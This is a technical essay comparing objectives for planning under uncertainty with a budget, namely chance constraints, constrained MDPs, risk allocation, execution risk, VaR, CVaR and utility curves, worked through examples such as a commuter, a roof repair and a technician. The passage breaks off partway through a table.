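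Algorithms that maximise the probability of staying within budget can leave the agent with no action to take once success is impossible. Hou and colleagues' pseudocode for updating a policy selects an action only if its probability of success is greater than zero, so it selects none in such a state. In their model of planning with incomplete information about the current state, they assume that the agent notices when it has exceeded its budget and stops acting. This is realistic for a car with an empty battery, which can't go any further, but not for a late commuter, who still has to get to work and would like to do so soon.

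Breaking ties by expected cost can guide the planner once success is impossible, provided that the average covers all runs. All actions then tie at zero probability of success, and the tie-break selects the one with the lowest expected remaining cost. The commuter who has missed his deadline therefore takes the route that is fastest on average. The version that averages only over successful runs can't do this. Kolobov and colleagues set the cost inside a dead end to zero for every policy, so a planner who treats an exceeded budget as a dead end remains indifferent between actions there. If a task has both a deadline and the possibility of permanent failure, the planner needs an extra rule, such as a finite penalty for failure, to choose well after the deadline.

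### When there is no tie to break

Expected cost affects the choice only between policies that are exactly equally likely to stay within budget. Suppose the commuter has 45 minutes. Cycling takes exactly 45, so it meets the deadline with probability 1. Always waiting for the train meets it with probability 0.999, since he can wait twice and still arrive after 43 minutes. No policy that starts with the train or the car is certain to meet the deadline, so the planner has to choose the bicycle. The commuter's average journey is then almost 8 minutes longer, and he avoids being late about one morning in a thousand.

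Some people would accept that exchange before an important meeting, but few would accept it every day. Often they want a high enough probability rather than the highest available. *Optimal Models with Maximizing the Probability of First Achieving Target Value* (2003) motivates the objective by citing decision makers who want a guarantee of performance "with some sufficiently high probability". A commuter satisfied with a probability of 0.99 can take the train, but to express that preference he has to set a required probability and minimise expected cost among the policies that meet it.

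## The case for limiting the overrun probability while minimising expected cost

For the commuter who is satisfied with a 0.99 probability of being on time, the planner has to

minimise E[C] subject to P(C ≤ B) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the highest overrun probability the commuter will accept, 0.01 in this case.

The two simpler objectives are extreme cases of this one. If α is 1, every plan is acceptable, so the planner minimises expected cost. If α is the lowest overrun probability that any plan achieves, the planner maximises the budget probability and breaks ties by expected cost.

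### Three ways to repair a roof

A school has a budget of 100 for a leaking roof and three plans to choose from.

| | Mean cost | Budget probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the roof | 80 | 0.85 |
| Re-cover it | 86 | 0.96 |
| Replace it | 97 | 0.99 |

Minimising expected cost leads a planner to patch the roof, which has a 15% chance of going over budget. Maximising the probability of staying within budget leads the planner to replace it. If the planner minimises expected cost but requires at least a 95% probability of staying within budget, patching is ruled out, and the planner re-covers the roof because that costs less on average than replacing it.

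Re-covering the roof instead of patching it adds 6 to the mean cost and 11 percentage points to the budget probability, or about 0.55 per point. Replacing it instead of re-covering it adds a further 11 to the mean cost for three more points, or about 3.7 per point. Few schools would pay that much unless an overrun were a disaster. If overrunning carries a fixed penalty, re-covering has the lowest expected total for any penalty between about 55 and 367. A head teacher who can't say whether an overrun would do 100 or 300 worth of harm should therefore re-cover the roof. Requiring a budget probability of at least 0.95 leads to the same choice, and the head teacher doesn't have to specify a penalty.

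A required probability has the weakness of introducing another cut-off. If the school asks for 0.97 instead of 0.95, it has to replace the roof, and if it asks for 0.995, no plan qualifies. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Risk-Aware Stochastic Physical Search* (Brown, Hudack and colleagues) gives an example with a bigger jump. An agent looks for an item at two sites and learns the price at each site only on arrival. A budget of 40 is enough for a success probability of 0.58, but any higher probability requires a budget of 80. Someone who asked for 0.60 because it is a round number would need twice the budget required for 0.58. It is safer to work out what each level of probability costs before choosing one.

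The constraint also does not reward safety beyond the required level. If a fourth plan had a mean cost of 86.1 and a budget probability of 0.999, the planner would still re-cover the roof to save 0.1 in expected cost. The constraint also does not distinguish an overrun of 1 from an overrun of 500, whereas a limit on CVaR would.

### A limit or a penalty

Someone who can put a price on an overrun could add it to the expected cost. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, tested what happens when the price is a guess. Their planner steered a simulated vehicle across a square containing an obstacle, minimising control effort plus a penalty for being inside the obstacle. They ran it with three penalties, each on 100 random obstacle positions.

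| Penalty | Lowest collision probability | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.122 |

With a collision penalty of 1, the vehicle always drove through the obstacle, because the detour added more cost than the penalty. With a penalty of 10, it sometimes went round and sometimes drove through. When the planner instead limited the collision probability to 0.01, the vehicle went round every time.

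The variation is reasonable if 10 really is the cost of a collision, since it makes sense to accept more risk where reducing it would add a lot to the cost. Ono and his co-authors grant that a penalty suits users who care mainly about the cost of failure. But a user who wants the risk below 1 per cent can't tell in advance which penalty will achieve that, and a penalty that works for one position of the obstacle may not work for another.

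### Randomised plans

Drawing lots between plans doesn't help with either of the simpler objectives, but it can help a planner who minimises expected cost under a chance constraint. Re-covering the roof exceeds the required probability of 0.95 by one percentage point, and the school pays for that extra point. If it instead draws lots, re-covering the roof with probability w and patching it otherwise, its probability of staying within budget is 0.85 + 0.11w, which reaches 0.95 when w is about 0.909. The expected cost is then 80 + 6w, or about 85.45, which is 0.55 less than the cost of always re-covering.

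Whether the lottery meets the requirement depends on when the school measures the risk. Before the draw, the overrun probability is 5 per cent. About one draw in 11 leaves the school with a patched roof and an overrun probability of 15 per cent, and the head teacher would have trouble explaining to the governors why this was decided by lottery. The case for mixing repairs is stronger for an education authority with 100 such roofs, which can re-cover 91 and patch 9 without a lottery and still keep the average budget probability just over 0.95. But the nine schools with patched roofs are each nearly four times as likely to overrun as the others, which matters if each school has to pay for its own overruns.

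There is little evidence about whether users accept randomised plans. Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, restrict their planner to deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. They say these policies are preferred in safety-critical fields such as aircraft operations because they are easier to explain and more reliable. They assume this without testing it on users, but it is plausible, and a saving of 0.55 on a cost of 86 would probably not persuade many people to accept a randomised plan. The saving can be larger when the deterministic options differ widely. If the school could only patch or replace the roof, a lottery between the two would meet the requirement at a mean cost of about 92.1 instead of 97.

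### Constrained MDPs limit an average

In a constrained MDP, the planner minimises a primary cost subject to limits on one or more secondary costs, for example minimising time with a limit on money. The limits apply to the average secondary costs, so a plan that meets them can still go over budget on individual runs. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (Khonji, 2023) mentions a drone that must keep its energy consumption below its battery capacity. Suppose the battery holds 100 units and a route uses 60 or 140 with equal probability. The average is 100, so the route meets the limit even though the drone runs out of power on half its flights.

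Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, describe a commuter who wants to get to work as fast as possible at an average price of at most 15 and an average effort of at most 10. The optimal policy is to run half the time and take a taxi the other half, which makes the average price exactly 15. If running is free, the taxi costs 30, so the commuter spends double the limit on half of the trips. This policy works for someone with a monthly travel allowance, but not for someone who has only 15 to spend on each trip.

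A low enough limit on the expected cost does control the overrun probability. By Markov's inequality, a cost that is never negative satisfies P(C ≥ B) ≤ E[C]/B, so keeping E[C] at or below αB keeps the overrun probability at or below α. But this limit is very strict. With a budget of 100 and α = 0.05, the school would need a plan with a mean cost of at most 5, even though re-covering the roof and replacing it both meet the actual requirement. Khonji notes that planners also use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a better bound for sums of independent costs. Both methods ensure that the chance constraint is met, but the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that meets it.

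A planner can use a constrained MDP to limit the overrun probability by defining a secondary cost that is 1 if the run exceeds its budget and 0 otherwise. The average of that cost is the overrun probability. The model then needs augmented states, which include the remaining budget, to record when the budget runs out. The methods for constrained MDPs still apply, but the problem is much larger. Ono and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs cannot guarantee a bound on the probability of breaking a limit, which is true of ordinary secondary costs such as money or energy but not of this one.

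One of these methods is CARL, the algorithm that Schmalz and Trevizan introduced in their 2025 paper. It uses scalarisation, which means combining several costs into one by putting a price on each secondary cost. In the roof example, the secondary cost is the overrun probability, with a limit of 0.05. At a price λ, each plan has the combined cost

E[C] + λ × (overrun probability − 0.05).

The planner finds the lowest combined cost at each price, then looks for the price that makes this lowest value as high as possible.

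| Price λ | Patch | Re-cover | Replace | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 96.2 | 82.0 |
| 54.5 | 85.45 | 85.45 | 94.8 | 85.45 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

The highest value is 85.45, at a price of about 54.5, where patching and re-covering tie. It equals the mean cost of the lottery between them, which is the best the school can do if it accepts randomised plans. CARL applies the same method to policies. At each price, it solves an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem by heuristic search. Once it has found the price with the highest value, it mixes the tied policies in proportions that meet the limits.

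Schmalz and Trevizan compared CARL with the two leading exact algorithms on 1,290 problem instances, allowing 30 minutes for each. CARL solved 1,264, while the older algorithms solved 808. On average it tried fewer than seven prices. It did worse on problems with a single lift and many limits on passengers' waiting times, and on a printer problem with a tight limit on component failures, because its search guidance doesn't take the limits into account. These tests limited averages, such as fuel used or blocks destroyed, so they show that planning with average limits has become much faster, but not how well CARL would handle the augmented states that an overrun probability requires.

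If the school insists on a deterministic choice, prices alone are not enough to find the best one. Khonji reports that finding the best deterministic policy for a constrained MDP is NP-hard even with two steps, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

### Splitting a risk limit between steps

Much of the work on chance constraints in planning comes from robotics, where the user wants a vehicle to avoid obstacles throughout its journey. The probability of avoiding obstacles at every step is hard to calculate, because the vehicle's positions at different steps depend on one another. The p-Sulu planner, which Ono and colleagues built for aircraft and spacecraft, avoids the calculation by dividing the risk limit among the steps.

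The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), so the planner can divide the allowed risk among the conditions. Let Δ be the highest acceptable probability that at least one condition fails. The planner gives each condition i a share δᵢ, with the shares adding up to at most Δ, and requires that condition i fail with probability at most δᵢ. The probability of at least one failure is then at most Δ, however the failures depend on one another. Each condition is easy to check on its own. If the vehicle's distance from a wall has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a share δ requires a planned distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). A share of 0.001 requires about 3.1 standard deviations, and a share of 0.01 requires about 2.3.

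The planner can divide the allowed risk among the parts of a plan to keep costs down. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver whose probability of crashing must not exceed 0.1 per cent. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should take most of the allowed risk at the corner.

The method is safe but conservative, because the true risk can be well below the limit, Δ. If no two failures can happen together, the sum of their probabilities equals the true risk. If the failures are independent, a limit of 1 per cent allows a true risk of more than 0.99 per cent. In the worst case, N failures always happen together, and the true risk may be only Δ/N. Obstacle problems are usually closer to the first case, because a vehicle seldom hits two separate obstacles on one run.

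How the planner divides the risk matters more in practice. Ono and colleagues ran 100 trials with a randomly placed obstacle and a risk limit of 0.01. They compared optimising the division of risk with dividing it equally and with a method that estimates the risk from 100 random samples.

| | Mean failure probability | Mean cost | Mean computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 0.0096 | 0.666 | 54.8 |
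| Equal shares | 0.0002 | 0.726 | 0.42 |
| 100 samples | 0.124 | 0.635 | 41.7 |

Dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps used only about 2 per cent of it, because most steps were nowhere near the obstacle and used little of their shares. Optimising the shares cut the cost by about 8 per cent but took over a hundred times as long. The sampling method had the lowest cost only because it exceeded the allowed risk by a factor of 12.

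Ono and Williams's original algorithm for improving the shares starts from a path that already meets every separate limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) points out that the algorithm therefore can't help find a first acceptable path. The paper's method instead takes risk from steps that don't need their full share and gives it to steps that exceed theirs.

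*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025; presented at ICAPS 2026) applies a similar idea to several robots that share one risk limit. Its planner minimises the total length of the robots' paths. If a robot can't find a path within its share of the limit, one version of the planner gives it spare risk from the others. In another version, each robot looks for a path that minimises length plus risk multiplied by a weight p. The planner raises p if the robots together use too much risk and lowers it if they use too little, much as CARL adjusts λ.

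They generated 1,500 problems with 5 or 10 robots in five environments, and tested limits ranging from the lowest feasible risk to the risk of the shortest paths. At the lowest limit, the version that transfers spare risk succeeded in about three quarters of cases, and the version with prices did better. Both succeeded nearly every time when the limit was slightly looser. When each robot had a fixed, equal share of the allowed risk, the planner never succeeded, because some robot always needed more than its share. Neither version is certain to find a solution when one exists. Risk in these experiments is a sum of learned hazard scores that rise as a robot approaches an obstacle, so keeping it below a limit does not guarantee any particular probability of collision.

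These systems limit the risk of collision or loss, and few deal with overspending. A p-Sulu user can ask to reach a place within 30 minutes, but the uncertainty is about the vehicle's position, and the planner sets the timetable. *Sequential Path Planning with a Multi-Vehicle Team Through Uncertain Risk Regions* (2026) limits the risk of crossing regions that can disable a vehicle. In one example, the team shortened its path by 7.1 per cent in exchange for one more vehicle.

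Dividing the risk between steps would also work badly for a budget, because an overrun depends only on the total cost, whereas a collision at any step is a failure. Suppose a project has ten independent tasks, each with a normally distributed cost with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The total has mean 100 and standard deviation 6.3, so a budget of about 110 is enough for a 0.95 probability of staying within it. A planner who splits the 5 per cent risk equally has to cap each task at about 15.2, which it exceeds with probability 0.005, and so needs a budget of about 152. This budget is larger because the caps don't let savings on one task offset overspending on another.

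### Execution risk

A policy can react to events, so its risk changes during a run. Execution risk is the probability of failing at the current step or later. In Khonji's definition, r(s) is the probability of failure in state s, and a policy that takes action a there has execution risk

ER(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) Σ T(s, a, s′) ER(s′).

The first term is the risk of failing now, and the second is the risk of surviving this step and failing later. At the last step, ER(s) equals r(s), so a planner can start there and work backwards. The chance constraint requires the execution risk at the start to be at most Δ.

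Suppose a rover's first position carries a risk of 0.01. It then reaches firm ground with probability 0.9, where its execution risk is 0.02, or loose ground with probability 0.1, where its execution risk is 0.2. At the start, its execution risk is

0.01 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.048,

which meets a limit of 0.05. If the rover reaches loose ground, its risk is four times the limit, yet it is still following an acceptable policy, because the limit applies to the whole mission as seen from the start. An operator who planned again from the loose ground with the same limit might find no acceptable policy at all. A user who wants the limit to hold throughout has to impose it in every state, which costs more and may be impossible.

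Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) used execution risk in RAO\*, a search algorithm for agents that are unsure which state they are in. RAO\* keeps an optimistic estimate of the execution risk of each partial policy and discards the policy if even this estimate exceeds the limit. Khonji's main examples of chance-constrained MDPs are again about physical danger: a rover that must avoid cliffs, and a self-driving car that minimises travel time with a limit on the probability of collision.

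Execution risk suits budgets much better than dividing the risk between steps does. If each state includes the remaining budget, the planner can set r to 1 when that budget is negative and to 0 otherwise. Execution risk is then the probability of exceeding the budget, and savings at one step carry over to the next. To count runs that never finish as overruns, the planner can also treat ending the last step anywhere but the goal as a failure, as Khonji does for problems with dead ends. Such runs still make the expected cost infinite, so the planner needs a finite cost for giving up, which Schmalz and Trevizan add in their experiments.

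### Learning to stay within a limit

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) model an agent that maximises its reward while a separate cost accumulates. The probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold d must be at most δ. The model discounts later rewards and costs by a factor γ per step. The agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples.

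The method tracks the remaining budget and works backwards to find the probability of overspending from each state. To keep the number of states finite, it rounds the starting budget down and every cost up, so rounding can never make a policy look safer than it is. It also assumes the worst transition probabilities consistent with the samples. A policy that meets the limit on overspending probability under these assumptions also meets the real limit with high probability. The method uses the same samples to check every policy, so it doesn't need new ones for each of what can be exponentially many policies.

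Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples they need is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

|S||A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The agent's reward may fall short by ε of the best policy that meets the limit with a margin of ρ. Halving ε or ρ quadruples the corresponding term. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The first term is the usual price of learning a good policy, and the second is the price of making sure that it is safe.

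They tested the method on a simulated electricity grid with a battery, where the total overload on the lines could exceed a threshold with a probability of at most 0.15. They compared it with a constrained MDP that guaranteed the same probability through a stricter limit on the average overload, derived from Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the chance-constrained method found the best policy in all 60 trials. The constrained MDP found no acceptable policy with up to 10,000 samples, though with perfect knowledge of the grid its reward would have been only about 0.2 per cent below that of the best policy.

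The guarantee covers only the number of samples. Lu and Yi assume that each action has a limited number of possible results and that a solver can find the best policy that passes the safety test. They don't claim that any solver can do this in polynomial time.

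## The case for counting the size of an overrun

The main objection to maximising the probability of staying within budget is that an overrun of 1 counts as much as an overrun of 1,000. Suppose a planner with a budget of 100 has two plans. Plan P costs 90 with probability 0.95 and 1,000 otherwise. Plan Q costs 90 with probability 0.90 and 110 otherwise.

| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Budget probability | 0.95 | 0.90 |
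| Expected cost | 135.5 | 92 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of runs | 545 | 110 |
| Mean overrun, counting runs within budget as zero | 45 | 1 |

Plan P has the higher probability of staying within budget, and would still have it even if its bad outcome cost a million. Plan Q is much better by the other three measures. It overruns twice as often, but by 10 instead of 900.

A chance constraint doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the planner requires a 0.95 probability of staying within budget, only plan P qualifies. If the requirement is 0.90, both plans qualify and the planner chooses plan Q for its lower expected cost.

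### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an older measure of a bad outcome. For a chosen fraction t, it is the (1 − t)-quantile of the cost, or the smallest budget that at most a fraction t of runs exceed:

VaRₜ(C) = min { v : P(C > v) ≤ t }.

VaR has the same weakness as the budget probability. At t = 0.05, VaR is 90 for plan P and 110 for plan Q, no matter how much plan P's worst outcome costs. Meggendorfer repeats an earlier description of VaR as "seductive, but dangerous" and gives a planning problem in which one action has the lowest VaR no matter how long its worst runs become.

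VaR can also discourage people from spreading a risk. Suppose a firm can send goods worth 1,000 in one lorry or split them equally between two, and each lorry independently has a 0.04 probability of losing its load. The expected loss is 40 either way. With one lorry, the VaR at t = 0.05 is zero, because the probability of any loss is below 0.05. With two lorries, the probability of losing at least one load is about 0.078, which is above 0.05, so the VaR is 500. A firm that minimises VaR, or maximises the probability of losing no more than 100, therefore puts everything in one lorry.

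The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction t of runs. With v = VaRₜ(C), Meggendorfer defines it as

CVaRₜ(C) = (1/t) × [ P(C > v) × E[C | C > v] + (t − P(C > v)) × v ].

The second term is needed when the runs that cost more than v make up less than a fraction t of all runs. For plan P and t = 0.1, v is 90. Runs that cost 1,000 make up half of the worst tenth, and runs that cost 90 make up the rest, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 90)/0.1 = 545. At t = 1 the CVaR is the expected cost, and as t approaches zero it approaches the worst-case cost. Plan Q has the lower CVaR at every t. In the lorry example, the CVaR at t = 0.05 is 800 for one lorry and 516 for two, so splitting the load is better by this measure.

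Banking rules use both measures. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) notes that VaR helped shape capital requirements under the Basel Accord. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) describe CVaR as the regulators' gold standard.

An equivalent formula, which *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses, connects CVaR with budgets:

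CVaRₜ(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/t }.

Here η is a trial budget, and the expectation is the mean overrun of that budget. For plan P at t = 0.1, a trial budget of 100 gives 100 + 45/0.1 = 550, and a trial budget of 90 gives the minimum, 545. A planner who minimises CVaR therefore minimises a mean overrun, but of a budget set by the formula.

### Computing a policy with the lowest CVaR

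CVaR is easy to calculate for a short list of plans. It is harder to minimise over policies, because which runs count as bad depends on the whole policy. The technician, for example, can pay 2 for a repair that works half the time, or 5 for a replacement that always works. If she always repairs, the worst half of her runs are those in which the first repair fails. These runs cost 2 for the failed repair plus an average of 4 for the repairs that follow, so the CVaR at t = 0.5 is 6. The 4 is the ordinary expected cost, which is the CVaR at t = 1, so a Bellman equation that used the same t in every state would give the wrong answer.

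Meggendorfer's solution is to split each run at the VaR, n. Runs that cost more than n are all among the worst fraction t and affect the CVaR only through their average, so from that point the best policy is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let Eₙ be the expected cost still to come after n has been spent, counting finished runs as zero. Then

CVaRₜ(C) = n + Eₙ/t.

If the technician always repairs and t = 0.25, n is 4. A quarter of the runs are then unfinished and will cost 4 more on average, so Eₙ is 1 and the CVaR is 4 + 1/0.25 = 8. Replacing the machine at once costs only 5, so a technician who minimises this CVaR replaces it at once.

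By the time spending reaches n, a policy has to have finished at least a fraction 1 − t of the runs and left the others in states from which the remaining expected cost is low. These aims can conflict, and Meggendorfer gives two ways to balance them. The first tries increasing values of n and solves a linear program for each, whose variables are the probabilities of each combination of state, amount already spent and action. It stops when n exceeds the lowest CVaR found so far, because the best policy's VaR can't be higher than that.

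The second method is a form of value iteration. For each state and each n, it computes every efficient trade-off between the probability of finishing at a cost of at most n and the expected cost beyond n. This is useful even to a planner who doesn't want to minimise CVaR. If n is the actual budget, the results include the highest achievable probability of staying within it, and show how far the mean overrun falls as the planner accepts a lower probability.

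Both methods take exponential time in the worst case, and an optimal policy may need exponential memory. If the optimal CVaR has only polynomial size, the linear-programming method takes polynomial time. Meggendorfer conjectures that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which would mean that no algorithm can avoid exponential time in general.

In Meggendorfer's tests, a robot had to reach its charging station while a janitor wandered across its path. On a version with 6,396 states, value iteration took 11 seconds and the linear programs took about 40 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for minimising expected cost. With twice as many states, value iteration took 221 seconds and minimising expected cost took 15. Value iteration also solved a model of a wireless network with 87,345 states in about a second. These results are encouraging, but every action in the tests cost 1 and the average totals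 were below 170. Costs in pounds or seconds could be much larger, and there would then be more values of n to try.

The problem becomes much harder if costs can be negative, for example because a rover's battery recharges in sunlight. Piribauer and Baier (2023) prove in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that an algorithm for deciding whether some policy has a better CVaR than a given threshold would also solve the Positivity problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence always stays non-negative. Whether any algorithm can solve that problem had been open for decades when they wrote. They prove the same result for the probability of staying within budget, so ignoring the size of overruns doesn't avoid the difficulty.

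Some researchers have tried tracking the risk level t instead of the total cost. In the technician's case, t would rise from 0.5 to 1 after a failed repair. Since t always lies between 0 and 1, a computer can divide its range into a manageable number of steps. Many algorithms have used this method since Chow and co-authors proposed it in 2015. However, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample, with rewards instead of costs, in which the method predicts a CVaR of 100 but picks an action whose true CVaR is 0. Godbout and Durand trace the error to assigning risk levels one step at a time, because the assignments may not together describe a single set of worst runs. They also prove that in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting level, and recommend computing a separate policy for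 each level of interest.

### Applying CVaR afresh at every step

A planner can recover a Bellman equation by applying CVaR at each step instead of once to the total. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), which is about routes for planetary rovers, calls the step-by-step version dynamic and the CVaR of the total static. In the dynamic version, the value of a state satisfies

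J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + CVaRₜ(J(s′)) ],

where the CVaR is over the possible next states s′. Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, prove a result of this form for a broad class of risk measures. The optimal policy needs only one action per state, and a planner who recalculates halfway through has no reason to change it.

However, J is not the CVaR of the total cost, because at each step the planner takes the worst outcomes of a quantity that already consists of worst outcomes, and the pessimism builds up. The technician example shows how much difference this can make.

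| Fraction t | Always repair: CVaR of the total | Always repair: CVaR at every step | Replace at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.33 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | infinite | 5 |

At t = 0.8 the two versions lead to different choices. At t = 0.5 the worst half of each repair's outcomes are all failures, so the step-by-step calculation treats the repairs as never working, and the total is infinite. Ahmadi and colleagues state that their total is finite whenever every policy has some chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. The repairs meet that condition, so the result needs a stronger condition when t is small.

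A Bellman equation also doesn't guarantee fast computation. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies the step-by-step measure to agents that are unsure which state they are in. Its algorithm for finding an optimal policy takes exponentially longer as it plans more steps ahead, so it is limited to short horizons.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) simplifies the objective further. It takes the CVaR of each action's immediate cost over the states the agent may be in, then averages over the future as usual. Existing planners can optimise this objective without modification. But if the agent knows its state and the price of each action, as the technician does, the CVaR of the immediate cost equals that price, so she is again minimising expected cost.

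### Choosing a utility curve

Expected utility can also count the size of an overrun, and it includes expected cost and the budget probability as special cases. A risk-averse planner has a concave utility curve, on which each further unit of cost does at least as much harm as the one before. Since plan Q has a lower CVaR than plan P at every level, plan Q has the higher expected utility on every such curve. Someone who prefers plan P must think that the harm rises sharply near the budget and levels off beyond it.

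In *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, Liu and Koenig (2008) use a curve for people who become less averse to risk as they grow richer:

U(w) = w − Dγʷ,

where w is wealth, D is positive and γ is between 0 and 1. The first term is neutral about risk, and the second is an exponential penalty that fades as wealth increases. This is a "one-switch" utility, because the preference between any two gambles changes at most once as wealth rises.

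Their first example is a game-show contestant who can leave with $500,000 or guess between two answers, winning $1,000,000 if right and $32,000 if wrong. Guessing wins $516,000 on average. However rich the contestant is, she should guess with a linear utility and leave with their exponential utility. With D = 10⁶ and γ = 0.999999, she should leave if she starts with less than about $1.35 million and guess if she has more.

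Their second example is a homeowner with termites. Treating the house herself costs $100 and works with probability 0.25, hiring a professional costs $1,000 and works with probability 0.95, and moving to another house costs $10,000 and always works. To minimise expected cost, she should keep treating the house herself until it works, which costs $400 on average. With the one-switch curve that Liu and Koenig choose and a starting wealth of zero, she should try four times herself, then hire a professional up to twice, and then move. She becomes more cautious as her losses grow, whereas a planner who maximises the probability of staying within budget may have to gamble when little of the budget is left.

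Liu and Koenig's algorithm finds such policies exactly. At very low wealth the exponential term dominates, so the best action in each state is fixed. The algorithm starts there and works upwards, recording the wealth levels at which the best action changes. It solved a block-stacking problem with 162 states in about 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier approximate method, though Liu and Koenig say it can also be slower than that method.

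Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022), in *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*, apply expected utility to hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, where the planner repeatedly breaks a task into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. How the planner breaks up a task can change the risk. In their example, a diver collecting ocean data can return to shore with an underwater glider in exactly 10 minutes. Returning alone takes 2 minutes with probability 0.8 and 20 minutes with probability 0.2, an average of 5.6 minutes.

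If the costs of a plan's parts are independent, a planner with an exponential utility can score each part separately and multiply the results. Alnazer and colleagues use this property to adapt existing search algorithms, but they don't test the adapted versions. They warn that with most other utility curves, including the one-switch kind, a planner may in the worst case have to check every way that every plan could unfold.

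They also criticise HTN planners that maximise the probability of staying under a cost limit, which they call risk neutral. The label is wrong, because a risk-neutral planner minimises expected cost and would choose plan Q, not plan P. However, a planner that maximises the probability of staying under the limit cannot represent how much worse a large overrun is than a small one.

### When the loss is all-or-nothing

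Defenders of maximising the probability of staying within budget can reply that the size of an overrun is sometimes irrelevant. A space probe that misses its launch window has to wait for the next one, whether it is ready a day late or a month late. If the costs of plans P and Q are measured in days of preparation and the next window is several years away, plan P is better because it misses the window half as often.

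CVaR can lead to a bad choice in such a case, because its calculation uses a fraction t chosen by the planner but not the budget. Suppose the probe must be ready within 100 days. One schedule takes 90 days with probability 0.99 and 500 otherwise, and another always takes 110. Over the worst tenth of runs, the first has a CVaR of 131 days and the second 110, so a planner who minimises CVaR picks the schedule that is certain to miss the window. Over the worst quarter, the first schedule's CVaR falls to 106.4 days, so the planner picks it instead. The positions of the planets fix the launch window, but nothing about the mission determines which fraction to use. Utility curves have a similar problem, as with the commuter who knows his deadline but not which λ describes him.

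This reply is convincing for launch windows, but many firm budgets are not all-or-nothing. For these, a planner can minimise the mean overrun, E[max(C − B, 0)], without choosing a risk level or a curve. Plan Q has a lower mean overrun than plan P (1 against 45), and the first probe schedule has a lower one than the second (4 against 10). This measure suits a contract with a fee for each day of delay, where every extra day does the same harm.

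The planner can often choose between plans without working out a full utility curve. Plan P has a 5 per cent chance of costing 1,000, plan Q has a 10 per cent chance of costing 110, and each otherwise costs 90. Plan P is therefore better if raising the cost from 90 to 110 does more than half as much harm as raising it from 90 to 1,000. This is clearly true when an overrun means a dead battery, because the vehicle is stranded whether the overrun is small or large. It is not true for a household that can borrow 10 from a neighbour but would lose its home over a debt of 900. If each unit of cost does equal harm and an overrun also brings a fixed penalty, plan P is better only if the penalty exceeds 870.

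It also matters whether spending can continue past the limit. A prepaid account that runs out at 100 can't produce a bill of 1,000, so the harm comes from leaving the task unfinished. A mission may have a hard limit on time and a soft one on money. The planner can then maximise the probability of meeting the launch date and still count the size of any overspending.

Finally, an overrun may look all-or-nothing only because someone else pays for most of it. If an insurer covers everything above 110, both plans cost the planner the same when they go wrong, so the planner should choose plan P. The insurer then pays 44.5 on average, and plan Q would still be much cheaper for the planner and insurer combined.

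## When the objectives choose different plans

If costs are whole numbers, the expected cost is the sum of the overrun probabilities at every possible budget:

E[C] = P(C > 0) + P(C > 1) + P(C > 2) + …

When costs are non-negative whole numbers, the expected cost equals the sum, over all whole-number budgets from 0 upwards, of the probability of exceeding each budget. A cost of 7, for example, exceeds only the seven budgets from 0 to 6, so its probability is counted seven times. For costs that aren't whole numbers, an integral replaces the sum. A planner who minimises expected cost therefore gives every budget equal weight, while one who maximises the probability of staying within budget considers only the actual budget.

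The technician can keep trying repairs, which cost 2 each and work half the time, or replace the machine for 5.

| Budget | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 | 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun probability if she keeps repairing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Overrun probability if she replaces | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

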